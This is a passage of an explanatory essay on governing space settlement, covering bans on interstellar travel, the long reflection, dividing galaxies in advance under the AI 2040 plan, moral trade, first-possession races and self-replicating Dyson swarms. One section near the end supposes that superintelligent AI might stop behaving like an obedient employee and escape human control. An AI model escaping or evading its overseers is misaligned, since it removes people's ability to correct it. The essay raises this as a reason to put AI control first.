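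Spreading out protects people from asteroids and nuclear war, but it makes this kind of catastrophe more likely, because each new settlement is another place where someone could start one. Suppose there are 100 million settled systems, and each has a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of starting one. The chance that one starts somewhere in the galaxy is then about one in 10,000 per year, about 63% over 10,000 years, and above 99.99% over 100,000 years. Stone concludes that such a disaster is practically certain over billions of years.

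The numbers in that example are invented, but the reasoning holds for any risk that stays above some fixed level. It fails if the risk falls fast enough. If the galaxy's yearly chance of disaster began at one in 10,000 and halved every thousand years, the total chance over all future time would be only about 13%. Stone allows that our descendants might become so wise that the risk drops to zero, but it would only need to keep falling fast enough. That would still be hard for millions of independent societies to achieve.

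Distance wouldn't protect the settlers either, at least for a very long time. A commenter on Stone's essay suggested that sending probes in opposite directions at close to the speed of light might put some people permanently out of danger. Another replied that two probes each moving at 70% of the speed of light would move at only about 94% of it relative to each other, so a disaster spreading at light speed could catch both. The expansion of the universe would eventually put them out of each other's reach, but that would take roughly 20 billion years.

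Stone wants a ban on interstellar travel until people know how to govern a galaxy. The government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would need to know every way of causing a galactic catastrophe or astronomical suffering, watch everything that might lead to either, and be able to stop it. It would also have to deal with any new alien civilisations. Stone admits that some of these requirements "basically describe God" and that the scheme sounds authoritarian. A long reflection might turn up something better, or humanity could build digital worlds at home instead of settling the galaxy.

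Stone also thinks that if aliens exist, humanity has no long-term future, because one of their civilisations would start the same kind of disaster. The ban is therefore most useful if there are no aliens. Torres makes the same assumption. Ćirković objects that this is a strange bet, since people who gave up space would leave it to whichever species came next. MacAskill guesses there is around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if all life on Earth died out. If he is right, there is about an even chance that permanent restraint would only change who settled the stars. A delay of a few centuries would hardly affect the odds of aliens settling it first.

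### Who decides that the wait is over

A ban needs a rule for ending it. If every government must agree to lift the ban, a single government that opposes settlement can keep it in place forever. If every government must agree to renew it, a single government that wants to launch can end it. Majority voting avoids both problems but lets a majority of countries open or close space for the rest. MacAskill doesn't propose a voting rule and says he has no good answer to how people should make collective decisions about space.

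A ban with an expiry date is poorly suited to a long reflection because it would have to be renewed repeatedly. The table shows how likely a 20-year ban would be to last through the whole reflection, for different chances of success at each renewal.

| Chance of each renewal | Ban lasts 300 years (14 renewals) | Ban lasts 1,000 years (49 renewals) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 87% | 61% |
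| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Real votes wouldn't be independent. Governments might renew the ban out of habit, or a country might suddenly gain the means to launch and lose interest in renewing it. Still, a ban can last for centuries only if renewal is almost certain every time, which makes it hardly temporary. Expiry dates work better for a delay of a few decades during which AI does much of the thinking.

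A temporary ban might also become permanent because of the people who run it. MacAskill describes how a world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure its power for the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". An agency policing a ban on space settlement could do the same. It would have to monitor launch sites around the world and be able to stop a launch, and for as long as it succeeded it would have no rivals beyond Earth. An expiry date would limit the agency only while others were strong enough to enforce it. Leaving enforcement to several governments that watched one another would be safer, although any of them might ignore violations by its allies.

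The few existing agreements offer some evidence of how long a pause might last. Intelsat's interim terms gave way to new ones roughly on schedule, but international agreements without a built-in deadline can evidently stay in place for a long time. The Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on space, has lasted nearly 60 years with practically no changes, and the treaty that froze territorial claims in Antarctica has no end date. Critics such as Hanson think holding space back that long would be dangerous in itself, even if nobody set out to abuse the delay.

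### Restraint that only some people practise

If only careful people wait, others who are less careful will claim space first. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and warn that whoever was most willing to grab newly valuable resources would be rewarded, and that more conscientious countries might lower their own standards to keep up. A country that renounced space unilaterally would therefore do little for the long reflection, and would probably have less say over what happened next.

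MacAskill hopes that repeated dealings would hold an agreement together. Countries that limit their industrial growth are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. If they face the same choice every year and can see what the other did last time, a country that cheats loses the other's future cooperation. Factories and power stations are hard to hide and take time to build, so this could work for large-scale mining or solar collectors near the Sun. It would work much less well for probes sent to other stars, because a launch happens once and no later punishment on Earth will bring the probe back. A launch may not require a conspicuous industry either, since the minimum energy for a very small, fast probe is less than humanity now uses in a day.

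Restraint between the stars probably depends on restraint at home, where rivals can still see what is happening and step in. MacAskill and Moorhouse think other countries would be more likely to intervene against a grab for resources that clearly broke international law. They also want countries to agree before anyone knows who will lead in AI. A country with a one-in-five chance of ending up with everything might accept a guaranteed fifth, but once it has won, it has no reason to share. An agreement to leave space alone has the same problem. According to MacAskill, it would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion, and the leading country would have the most to lose.

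MacAskill expects governments to take the subject seriously only when large-scale settlement is perhaps a few years away, which may leave little time to negotiate. He thinks the world probably won't choose to delay, so he also asks how people should divide space if settlement goes ahead, including whether everyone should get an equal share and what to set aside for people who haven't been born yet.

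## The view that space should be divided before anyone settles it

Countries that agree to wait may spend the time preparing to race, because whoever moves first when the wait ends could still take everything. If space were divided in advance, with everyone owning a fixed share that others respected, nobody would gain by arriving first. People could settle their share at once or, if they were still unsure what they value, leave it alone for a thousand years. Humanity wouldn't have to agree on when the long reflection was over, or on what it had concluded.

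In Wei Dai's model of two players, A and B, competing for a galaxy, a race to outspend each other leaves both with 0.75 of a galaxy, while equal shares fixed beforehand leave both with 1. But once B stops spending, A can take the whole galaxy while spending almost nothing and finish with 1.5. If the only penalty is having to give back what it took, A has nothing to lose by trying. Even if A would forfeit everything it owned, it would still gain on average by cheating unless B had at least a one-in-three chance of catching it. A division therefore needs penalties as well as shares, and it is far from clear that anyone could impose them between stars.

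### The size of an equal share

Ord estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so dividing them equally among the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today would give each person about 2.4. Smaller shares would still be generous. The table assumes 100 billion stars per galaxy.

| What people divide | Each person's share |
|---|---|
| The Sun's output | More than 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses now |
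| The Milky Way | 12 stars |
| The 20 million galaxies in reach at a tenth of the speed of light | 240 million stars |
| All 20 billion reachable galaxies | 240 billion stars |

Someone who mainly wants a comfortable life would gain little by owning a thousand galaxies instead of one. They have little reason to risk a secure share for a chance at a larger one, so an equal division is easier for them to accept. This reasoning applies less to people whose goals are always better served by more resources. For someone who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible, a thousand galaxies are a thousand times as good as one.

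The average also leaves out large differences between galaxies. Some have thousands of times as many stars as others, and settlers could reach the nearest ones billions of years before the farthest reachable ones. A fair division would need a lottery or some way of comparing the value of different galaxies.

### The plan in *AI 2040*

The most detailed scheme so far is in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026). The group, known for its forecasts of AI progress, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and slow AI development together, so that superintelligent AI arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Neither country has a decisive lead by then, and the AI systems help governments plan the settlement of space.

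An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe how the division might work. Each person receives a claim, which a commenter on *AI 2040* valued at about a ten-billionth of everything in reach. Owners can sell their claims, including for assets on Earth. The supplement considers a waiting period before sales, but describes even that as somewhat paternalistic. One plan sets aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. Another would distribute 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Slavery and torture are forbidden everywhere, and a superintelligent AI on each probe might stop settlers from seizing other people's property.

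The authors concede that it may take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence) to define slavery and torture precisely. One difficulty is knowing which experiences are bad for whoever has them. If AI systems could settle that, they could probably settle most other philosophical questions soon afterwards, so it is less clear why people should choose an allocation first. One of the authors replied that leaving such problems to the AIs is basically the right approach, and that the epilogue only sketches what the AIs' answer might look like. The same author expects that making AI systems that good at philosophy will be hard. On this account, AI systems would do much of the reflection before space is divided.

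The plan's supporters also doubt that politicians are ready to discuss it. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, says the team moved the discussion of galaxies out of the main text because it feared this would put off policymakers in Washington. But a division can prevent a race only if governments agree to it before the race begins.

### Moral trade

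Once people own shares, they can exchange them. Moral trade is an exchange between people with different values that leaves each of them better off by their own standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss it in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, where they ask whether people who never agree about ethics could still get most of what they want.

Suppose Nora and Victor each own half of every reachable galaxy. Nora cares only about the Milky Way, which she wants to keep wild. Victor wants as many flourishing worlds as possible and doesn't mind where they are. Nora gives Victor her half of all the other galaxies in return for his half of the Milky Way. She now has the whole Milky Way, and Victor has almost 20 billion galaxies instead of 10 billion. Each gets nearly everything they wanted without persuading the other of anything.

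The trade works because Nora and Victor want different things from space. If both wanted as much of it as possible, Nora for art and Victor for happiness, swapping galaxies wouldn't help either of them. They might still do better by agreeing to fill their galaxies with happy artists.

Owners could also bargain over how someone else uses a galaxy. A seller who feared that a buyer would create suffering might accept a much lower price if the buyer allowed inspections designed to reveal only suffering.

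Nora and Victor can complete their exchange before anyone leaves Earth, but a promise about future conduct is much harder to enforce. In an example from Forethought, Earl, on Earth, agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible). In return, Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run digital copies of Earl. From far away, Earl can't tell whether Andy's computers are running the copies or more hedonium. Even if he could, news of Andy's cheating would take about two million years to reach him, and he would have been making hedonium all that time.

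Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who didn't care about suffering could threaten to create it unless others met their demands. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this seriously because even a few such threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the value gained from trade.

### Whether the rich would buy everything

If people can sell their claims, those who start with the most money may end up with most of space. One critic of *AI 2040* compares its plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s. The government gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a small group controlled much of the country's most valuable industry.

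The comparison is imperfect. Russians were selling during an economic collapse, whereas everyone in *AI 2040* receives a yearly dividend, which reaches $1.6 million by 2035 according to *Introducing Plan A*. Few people would have to sell. Also, some of the largest Russian fortunes came from a later scheme, in which the government gave insiders stakes in oil and metal companies as security for loans that it never repaid.

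The concentration of ownership would depend mostly on the price. The world's assets are worth very roughly $500 trillion, or $25,000 for every reachable galaxy. Investors who spent a tenth of those assets would get a tenth of the galaxies at that price, or all of them at $2,500 each. The commenter who valued the claims doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of owners, even if most cared only a little about their galaxies. That is plausible if people want a few years' income for a claim, but not if most would take $6,000 for their 2.4 galaxies. Buyers who paid very little might not keep what they bought, because a later government could call the sales unfair and cancel them.

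The critic thinks this inequality would matter more than inequality does now. A rich person soon has as much house as anyone could want, but more energy can keep a mind running longer, so someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The critic would make shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or lease them out for a thousand years. Many countries already ban people from selling their organs, and Americans can't sign away their future Social Security payments.

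But a complete ban would also stop Nora and Victor from trading, and trades like theirs are one of the best reasons to give people shares. Governments could instead let owners trade space for other space, but not for anything on Earth. Billionaires would then have no more to offer than anyone else. They would probably try to get around the rule, for instance by secretly paying people to accept bad swaps, but buying billions of galaxies that way would be hard to hide.

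### Racing for shares instead of stars

Fixed shares end a race for territory, but people may then race for whatever determines the shares. The *AI 2040* supplement makes this point about bargaining power. If people expect the strongest to get the most, they will spend the years before superintelligence trying to improve their position when they should be working together to reduce risks. The critic points out that wealth has the same effect if it can buy galaxies. People would try to get rich before the division and would oppose any safety measure that delayed their profits.

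Rewarding altruism could make this worse. If ten percent of the reachable universe, about 2 billion galaxies, were set aside for the reward and a million people qualified, each would get 2,000 galaxies on top of the roughly 2.2 that everyone would get from an equal division of the rest. With a prize that large, people would work hard to look altruistic. Judges could avoid this by counting only what people did before they heard of the prize, but people who have read the plan already know about it.

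If people can copy themselves, giving each person an equal share creates another race, to make the most copies. If one person and all their digital copies each made one new copy a year, they would outnumber everyone now alive after 33 years. Governments could count a person and all their copies as one person. That might work for exact copies, but governments would also have to decide how to count copies that had changed and children designed to share their parents' values. The simplest solution is to give shares only to people alive on a particular date, but this leaves out everyone born later.

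### Releasing space in stages

Holding back some resources for later generations would help with that. In the *AI 2040* version that releases 10% now, everyone would still get about a quarter of a galaxy in the first release. The later release dates are less practical. If each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the tenth release would come after 10 billion years. Most of the galaxies reachable today would be out of reach by then, so someone would have to send probes much earlier to hold them for their future owners. If each release were split equally among everyone alive at the time, the families or groups that multiplied fastest would get the most, and frontier selection would return in another form.

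The critic who proposed inalienable shares would divide much less of space at first. People would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now, and some later contest or civic process would assign each further 1,000-light-year-thick shell. The first sphere contains very roughly 10 million stars, or one for every 800 people. It makes up less than a billionth of a billionth of the reachable universe by volume, so later generations would allocate almost everything. There would be about 16.5 million shells, and if settlers travelled at close to light speed, people would have to allocate one roughly every thousand years to keep ahead of them.

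The great advantage of this plan is that people could fix mistakes between rounds. They would need to, because the winners of early rounds could use their winnings to become more capable and win again. The critic accepts that later contests would have to adjust for this. Owners near the edge of the first sphere would also have a head start in taking the next shell if anyone ignored the rules.

A commenter on Forethought's article on policing space wanted people to begin more slowly and much closer to home. Everyone's resources would grow tenfold, people would see what went wrong, and only then would resources grow tenfold again. It would take 13 or 14 of these steps to go from the energy an average person uses now to an equal share of the Sun's output, and about 21 more to reach an equal share of the reachable universe. Ord's long reflection relies mainly on thinking and argument, while these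 steps would also show how people behave when they have far more power and are still close enough for others to intervene.

### Dogma and dictators

Dividing space gives a share to people whose values others find abhorrent. One commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that it was wise to hand large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. Another answered that the obvious alternative was an all-out struggle over whose ideas would rule, and that the winner might be no better. Europeans fought many wars over religion before learning to tolerate one another, and toleration has worked better than most other arrangements people have tried.

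How much this matters depends partly on whether the owners could change their minds. The second commenter expected few dogmatic settlers to keep exactly the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years, and probably not for more than a few hundred. But another commenter pointed out that believers could ask an AI to keep them faithful. Others might do the same to prove their loyalty, and the practice could spread without anyone planning it. The reply was that few people would be both so orthodox and so strategic. This isn't convincing, because copying one's neighbours doesn't take much strategy. Religions changed in the past partly because nobody could reliably control what their grandchildren believed, and AI might make such control possible.

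A rule might forbid people from making permanent commitments until they understood what they were giving up. Settlers might also have a right to leave, though this would do little for people raised never to want to leave. Some commenters preferred to have AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition. But a person who had thought for a thousand years might want things that seem alien to them today, and it isn't obvious why they should accept those wants as their own now.

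Dividing space in advance at least limits the damage that bad values can do. If a quarter of owners used their shares in ways that everyone else considered worthless, the others would still have 15 billion galaxies, whereas they might have none if one fanatic won a race to claim space. This reasoning fails if some owners create suffering on a huge scale, because the suffering could outweigh the good that others do. Prohibitions on such uses therefore matter at least as much as the size of the shares.

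It also matters whether shares go to people or to governments. China has about 17% of the world's population, so dividing space among countries by population would give its government about 3.4 billion galaxies. One critic fears that such a deal could let a dictator rule as many as 10^52 future people and oblige other countries to respect the arrangement. Giving the shares directly to citizens would be safer, but a government that controls its citizens on Earth could probably make them hand over their claims.

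### Whether anyone would honour the claims

All of this assumes that property survives the arrival of superintelligent AI. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that once machines can replace human workers, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time, or to their heirs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dos Capital* that they were too quick to assume human owners would keep control of their property.

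Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* makes a similar objection to people who expect to exchange their OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies, an expectation he attributes to a lack of imagination. He thinks it would be strange for property rights to survive, but not for humanity to go extinct.

A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* described one way property might survive the arrival of superintelligence. Companies train AI systems to act like good remote workers, who serve their users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board. If AI goes from that level to superintelligence very quickly, there may be no time to give it different aims. Policymakers would then ask obedient superintelligences how to avoid disaster, and get excellent advice. Ownership could continue because nobody had told the AI systems to abolish it. This argument relies on a weak assumption, that a system that behaves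 like a good employee will keep doing so once it is far more capable than its employers.

If AI escapes human control, no human will own a galaxy, whether people raced to claim space, waited, or divided it first. Lermen's objection is therefore a reason to put controlling AI ahead of any plan for space, but it isn't a reason to race for space instead of dividing it.

A plan to divide space faces a greater danger if AI remains obedient, but only to a few people. Those people could take whatever they liked, with no practical need to honour the claims of 8.3 billion others. An earlier promise would bind them only if people had built it into the AI systems, or if someone else was still strong enough to enforce it. *AI 2040* relies on the United States and China staying roughly level and being able to inspect each other's data centres until the AI systems are trustworthy. If either country pulled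 far ahead before then, it could keep the galaxies for itself.

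## The view that expansion should not wait

Plans to delay expansion into space or divide it in advance need someone powerful enough to stop people from leaving early. Hanson thinks such power would be worse than the problem it solves. Others who oppose waiting argue that nobody will pay to open a frontier without a right to keep what they find, or that every year of delay wastes an enormous amount of matter and energy.

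### A government strong enough to stop change

Hanson's case against the long reflection starts with the observation that irreversible change is common. Millions of people make small choices that push society in the same direction, and within a few decades it has changed so much that reversing the change would be extremely difficult. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, which Hanson regards as exceptional and localized dangers. Ord hopes a bare minimum of binding international rules could keep humanity safe, but Hanson thinks stopping irreversible change would require a true world government.

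That government might also never step down. After centuries of discussion in a static world, many people would come to see it as normal, or even ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Hanson quotes another critic, Felix Stocker, who asks why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

These objections are weaker against a ban that covers only space settlement. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time while they consider an especially important decision, and whether to launch probes to other stars could be such a decision. A defender of the long reflection suggested that it only has to rule out changes that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson replied that with enough money and coordination, people could reverse almost anything short of extinction.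 But that doesn't seem true of probes already travelling to other stars at close to the speed of light.

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a strong world government within a few centuries, because human organisations keep growing and most people want more regulation of big problems. Such a government might control population growth, economic competition and changes in values. Independent space colonies could undo that control, so the government would be tempted to ban them. The ban would fail if even one group escaped and kept expanding. A commenter pointed out that people escape even from North Korea, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce the number of escapes to zero forever.

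Hanson also estimates that humanity, if it survives, will meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, and that it would then be at a great disadvantage if it had stayed at home. This counts mainly against a permanent ban, as does the chance that aliens would settle the stars in our place.

### Whether values improve while people wait

A world government might do harm even if it were gentle and kept its promise to step down. In *When Culture Stops Evolving*, an Over the Mountains interview, Hanson describes culture as a Darwinian process that used to keep people's values suited to the world they lived in. He thinks the conditions for this have broken down over the last three centuries, partly because cultures have become less diverse. Values still change, but there is less competition to remove harmful changes. In October 2026, he wrote on his blog *Overcoming Bias* that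 unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation", civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely.

On this account, a long reflection would make the problem worse by leaving one global culture debating for centuries without rivals. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* (2022) raises the related worry that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. Someone in an online exchange about deliberation and competition noted that today's standards of reasoning come largely from the European Enlightenment, and that they spread mainly through conquest or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to become as rich. Without that pressure, societies might slip back into poorer reasoning.

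In *The past and future of good and evil* (2026), Hanson argues that if today's values are drifting, it seems bad to set up a world government to protect them from competition. In Hanson's view, anyone who wants to preserve something unusual, such as open inquiry, should make it part of a culture that can compete, meaning one where capitalism runs most things.

The weak point in Hanson's argument is that "adaptive" values are only those that help a culture survive and spread. By his own account, war drove most cultural evolution in the farming era, and the strongest selection usually worked through behaviour that people considered evil. Paul Christiano prefers to separate deliberation from competition, because competition favours ideologies that spread easily and people who can win fights.

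Part of this disagreement is about values. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of human minds copied into computers. He told critics that that world probably contains more of what he values than today's, and that he would prefer even an unregulated version of it to an endless long reflection. People who want the future to be good by present standards have less reason to agree. They still have reason to worry that isolation could damage the thinking they are waiting for, but a ban on launches alone would let countries, companies and cultures on Earth keep competing.

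### Investors who can keep what they find

Opening a frontier costs a lot before it pays anything. First possession, the rule that an unowned thing belongs to whoever takes it first, gives people a reason to bear that cost.

Carl Shulman, who argued that settlers with good aims could keep up with Locusts, has also estimated what a settlement around another star could produce. He assumes robots that can build solar collectors and computers on arrival. Sending goods home would be slow or wasteful, but the settlement could transmit research results, designs and entertainment. If it captured only as much light as reaches Earth's surface, it would collect about a million times the energy used for the trip in its first year of operation.

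At an interest rate of 7%, income that arrives in 100 years is worth about 1/1,400 as much as income today. That single year's energy would still be worth about 700 times the energy the mission used. A Dyson swarm would collect roughly two billion times more. But if the income took 1,000 years to arrive, even a Dyson swarm would be unprofitable at that rate, so slow ships would need investors willing to accept a much lower one.

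The investors would also need the settlers to keep honouring their claim. A 2% chance each year of losing the investment would leave them a 13% chance of still owning it after a century. If the settlers traded with everyone on equal terms, whoever had paid for the trip would gain no more than anyone else, so everyone would prefer someone else to pay. Shulman thinks a large government or rich people who wanted to go might fund the mission anyway.

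If returns are this high, investors don't need to keep everything they reach. An investor who kept only 1% of a 700-fold return would still get back seven times the cost. They also might not hurry. If a robot economy at home were doubling every few months, interest rates would be so high that investors would do better to stay in the solar system until growth slowed.

Other advocates of property rights in space appeal to survival. Milligan (2011), in *Property rights and the duty to extend human life*, reconstructs their reasoning as an "argument from duty". It holds that people have a duty to ensure that humanity survives, which eventually means living beyond Earth. The opportunity to start may last only centuries. Private companies may be best placed to use it, but they won't invest enough without property rights, so governments should recognise such rights, first on asteroids and later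 on the Moon and planets.

Milligan, who later helped to propose the one-eighth limit, suspects that licences to extract minerals might not be enough, because mining in space needs huge, risky investments with no early return, and companies like assets they can sell. Since then, private companies have made launches much cheaper without owning any part of the Moon, so property rights were evidently not necessary for that step, though they might still matter for mining.

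Milligan accepts a duty to extend human life but denies that it overrides all others. Settling other worlds would probably require genetically modifying people and other creatures, and therefore experimenting on animals. Leaving the solar system would require nuclear technology. These could conflict with a duty to live more justly and do less harm to the environment on Earth. He concludes that survival gives people some reason to recognise property in asteroids, but other reasons may outweigh it. Survival gives even less support to a race, because a duty to ensure that somebody settles space doesn't require letting the first to arrive own it.

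### How racing uses up the prize

Awarding resources by first possession can also waste most of their value. At noon on 22 April 1889, the United States opened about two million acres of Oklahoma, land it had taken over from the Creek and Seminole nations. Roughly 50,000 people rushed in to claim about 12,000 farms. Suppose each farm was worth $1,000 and four equally matched people wanted it. A one-in-four chance is worth $250, so each of them might spend up to that much on faster horses, scouting and weeks of camping at the border. Together they could spend the full $1,000 without making the land more productive.

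A race to claim land can waste money even when people don't physically race to reach it. The Homestead Act of 1862 gave settlers up to 160 acres if they lived on the land and farmed it for five years. The economists Terry Anderson and Peter J. Hill argued in *The Race for Property Rights* (1990) that rules like this led people to settle too early, which used up much of the land's value.

Suppose it costs $1,000 to set up a farm that would earn $20 in its first year if started now. The amount the land could earn rises by 3% a year, whether or not anyone has settled it, and the interest rate is 5%. The farm's future income is worth $1,000 today, so a settler who starts now only breaks even. Someone who already owned the land would wait about 30 years, until it could earn $50 a year, the same as the yearly interest on the setup cost. The farm would then be worth $2,500, a profit of $1,500, which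 is worth about $330 today. But if the land goes to whoever settles first, someone will settle it as soon as they can break even, and the $330 is lost.

A race wastes less if one claimant has a big advantage, as the economist Dean Lueck showed in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (1995). Suppose one settler can set up the farm for $600 while everyone else needs $1,000. That settler only has to move just before the others would break even, and makes $400. With no rivals, the settler would do best to wait about 13 years, for a profit worth $458 today. The race costs this settler only about an eighth of the possible gain.

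Letting space go to whoever arrives first has a drawback whether or not the race is close. Two evenly matched countries could waste most of the value of what they were racing for. If one country were far ahead, the race would waste much less, but that country could take nearly everything and close off everyone else's choices. Hanson has conceded that in his frontier model, which has little innovation or infrastructure, a race seems to make settlement too fast.

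People can have secure property without a race. In 1901, the US government opened part of Oklahoma by lottery instead of a land run, and the winners had the same reason to improve their farms as settlers who had raced for theirs. Rewarding whoever comes first makes more sense when someone has to search for the resource, as with ore hidden in an asteroid. It makes less sense for stars, since astronomers can already see a great many of them.

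### What delay costs

The estimates in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, seem at first to support very rapid expansion into space. *Astronomical Waste* assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than 10^13 potential lives. If computers built around the stars simulated human minds instead, each second would lose about 10^29 potential lives.

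Bostrom nevertheless concludes that people who want as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while extinction would lose all of them. He estimates that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom's title uses "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delay, but many writers now use the phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion, according to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*.

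Ord calculates that about three galaxies move out of reach each year. Christiano roughly estimates that society loses more in total, about a billionth of the future's value for each year of delay. He doesn't break his estimate down, but Ord's figure leaves out the starlight wasted while people wait. The table extends both yearly rates to longer delays.

| Delay | Galaxies lost (Ord) | Share of reachable universe lost (Ord) | Share of value lost (Christiano) |
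|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | About 3 | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 years | 3,000 to 4,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 million years | 3 to 4 million | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

On Ord's figures, a thousand years of reflection would be worthwhile if it improved the use of the remaining galaxies by one part in five million. A million years would need an improvement of only 0.02%.

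Speed matters more to people who care mainly about those already alive. Bostrom points out that they have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people alive today will die of old age before new technology can save them. But this is mostly a reason to develop medicine faster. About 60 million people die each year, and launching probes sooner would save few of them unless they needed resources from other stars to stay alive.

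A small chance that the delay never ends would matter far more than the galaxies lost in the meantime. Hanson fears that a ban on settlement could become permanent. If the chance of that were 1%, the expected loss would be 1% of everything humanity could reach, as much as Ord thinks would be lost in 50 million years of delay. Waiting could still be worth it if it reduced the chance of a disastrous lock-in by more than one percentage point, but nobody has a reliable estimate of either chance.

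These figures also apply only if everyone waits. Christiano says that society as a whole would lose little by waiting, but that there is an advantage to reaching nearby stars first if whoever arrives first can keep them. He expects strong global coordination before settlement begins, with quick agreements to protect people who want more time to think.

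## Whether a head start in the solar system becomes permanent

Waiting does little harm as long as nobody gets far ahead in the meantime, but in the solar system somebody might. Self-replicating machines could double in number repeatedly, and whoever started first could have many times more of them than anyone else by the time the material ran out. How much a lead of a few months matters depends mostly on how long each doubling takes.

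### Taking Mercury apart

The usual timetable comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which works out how machines might turn the planet Mercury into a Dyson swarm. The machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. A tenth of the power goes into throwing material off the planet, for instance with electromagnetic launchers, and the rest goes into refining the material or is lost. Half of the material is suitable for making collectors, which are working in orbit around the Sun five years after the material is launched. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, where the machines use it to launch more material.

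Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, and the model assumes that a third of it becomes useful power. Lifting a kilogram off the planet takes about nine megajoules, and a square metre of collector weighs about four kilograms. On these figures, one square kilometre of panels can power the launch of enough material in a year for more than 100 square kilometres of new ones. The five years are therefore a delay, and the swarm doubles in much less time. It has to grow from one square kilometre to about 4 × 10^16, which means 55 doublings in roughly 36 years, or one every eight months.

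The machines use up Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, most of it in the last four years. The swarm doubles every eight months, or six times in four years, so when those four years begin the machines have used only about one sixty-fourth of the planet. If processing took one year instead of five, the swarm would double about every ten weeks and be finished in roughly a decade.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, examines how waste heat would limit the speed of taking the planet apart. The work requires 1.8 × 10^30 joules. If 1% of that became heat at the surface over four years, the surface would have to reach about 2,400 kelvin to radiate it away, which is hot enough to melt rock. Keeping the surface at 1,000 kelvin would stretch the work to more than a century. This limit matters mainly to someone who wants the whole planet, since on the same assumptions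 machines could launch the first thousandth of it within a few months.

### When a lead grows

Suppose A and B each start with a swarm of one square kilometre that doubles every D months, and B starts d months after A. After t months, A has 2^(t/D) square kilometres and B has 2^((t − d)/D). A's swarm is therefore 2^(d/D) times as large as B's, and this ratio stays constant for as long as both keep doubling.

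| B's delay | Doubling every year | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.09 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 64 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 2.8 times | 4,096 times |
| 4 years | 16 times | 64 times | 280 trillion times |

A head start would give almost no advantage if the machines copied themselves slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg mention a self-replicating probe, designed in 1980, that would take 500 years to copy itself. With machines like that, a four-year lead would leave A less than 1% larger than its rival.

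B can close the gap by starting with more collectors or by doubling them faster. If A's collectors double every eight months, and B starts four years later but doubles its collectors every six months, B catches up 12 years after it starts, long before either runs out of material. A modest improvement in the machines can therefore outweigh a lead of several years, unless A copies it.

The ratio of A's size to B's grows if the growth rate rises over time. Suppose an economy's size is proportional to 1/(T − t), so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before and the formula reaches infinity at time T. If B follows the same path d years behind, A is 1 + d/(T − t) times as large as B. With a delay of one year, A is 1.1 times as large when ten years remain, twice as large when one year remains, and 13 times as large when one month remains. No real economy can reach infinite size, but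 A could be far ahead before something stopped the acceleration.

Whether the lead lasts depends on what happens when growth stops. If A and B each had their own planet, B would finish a little later and end up with as much as A. If both were mining Mercury, they would split it according to their relative size at the end. With eight-month doublings, a six-month lead would get A about 63% of the planet, and a four-year lead would get A about 98%. B could never make up the difference, because there would be no material left for it to use to grow.

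### Three stages

Jordan Stone, who wants a ban on interstellar travel, divides the contest for humanity's future into three stages. In the first, someone might win control of Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, someone might win the solar system by building a Dyson swarm, and if that fails too, the contest moves to the galaxy. Stone guesses that the first stage settles about 70% of the long-term future and the second about 30%, leaving almost nothing for the third. Anyone who wanted other stars would do better to capture the Sun's power first, because they could also use it to stop other people's probes.

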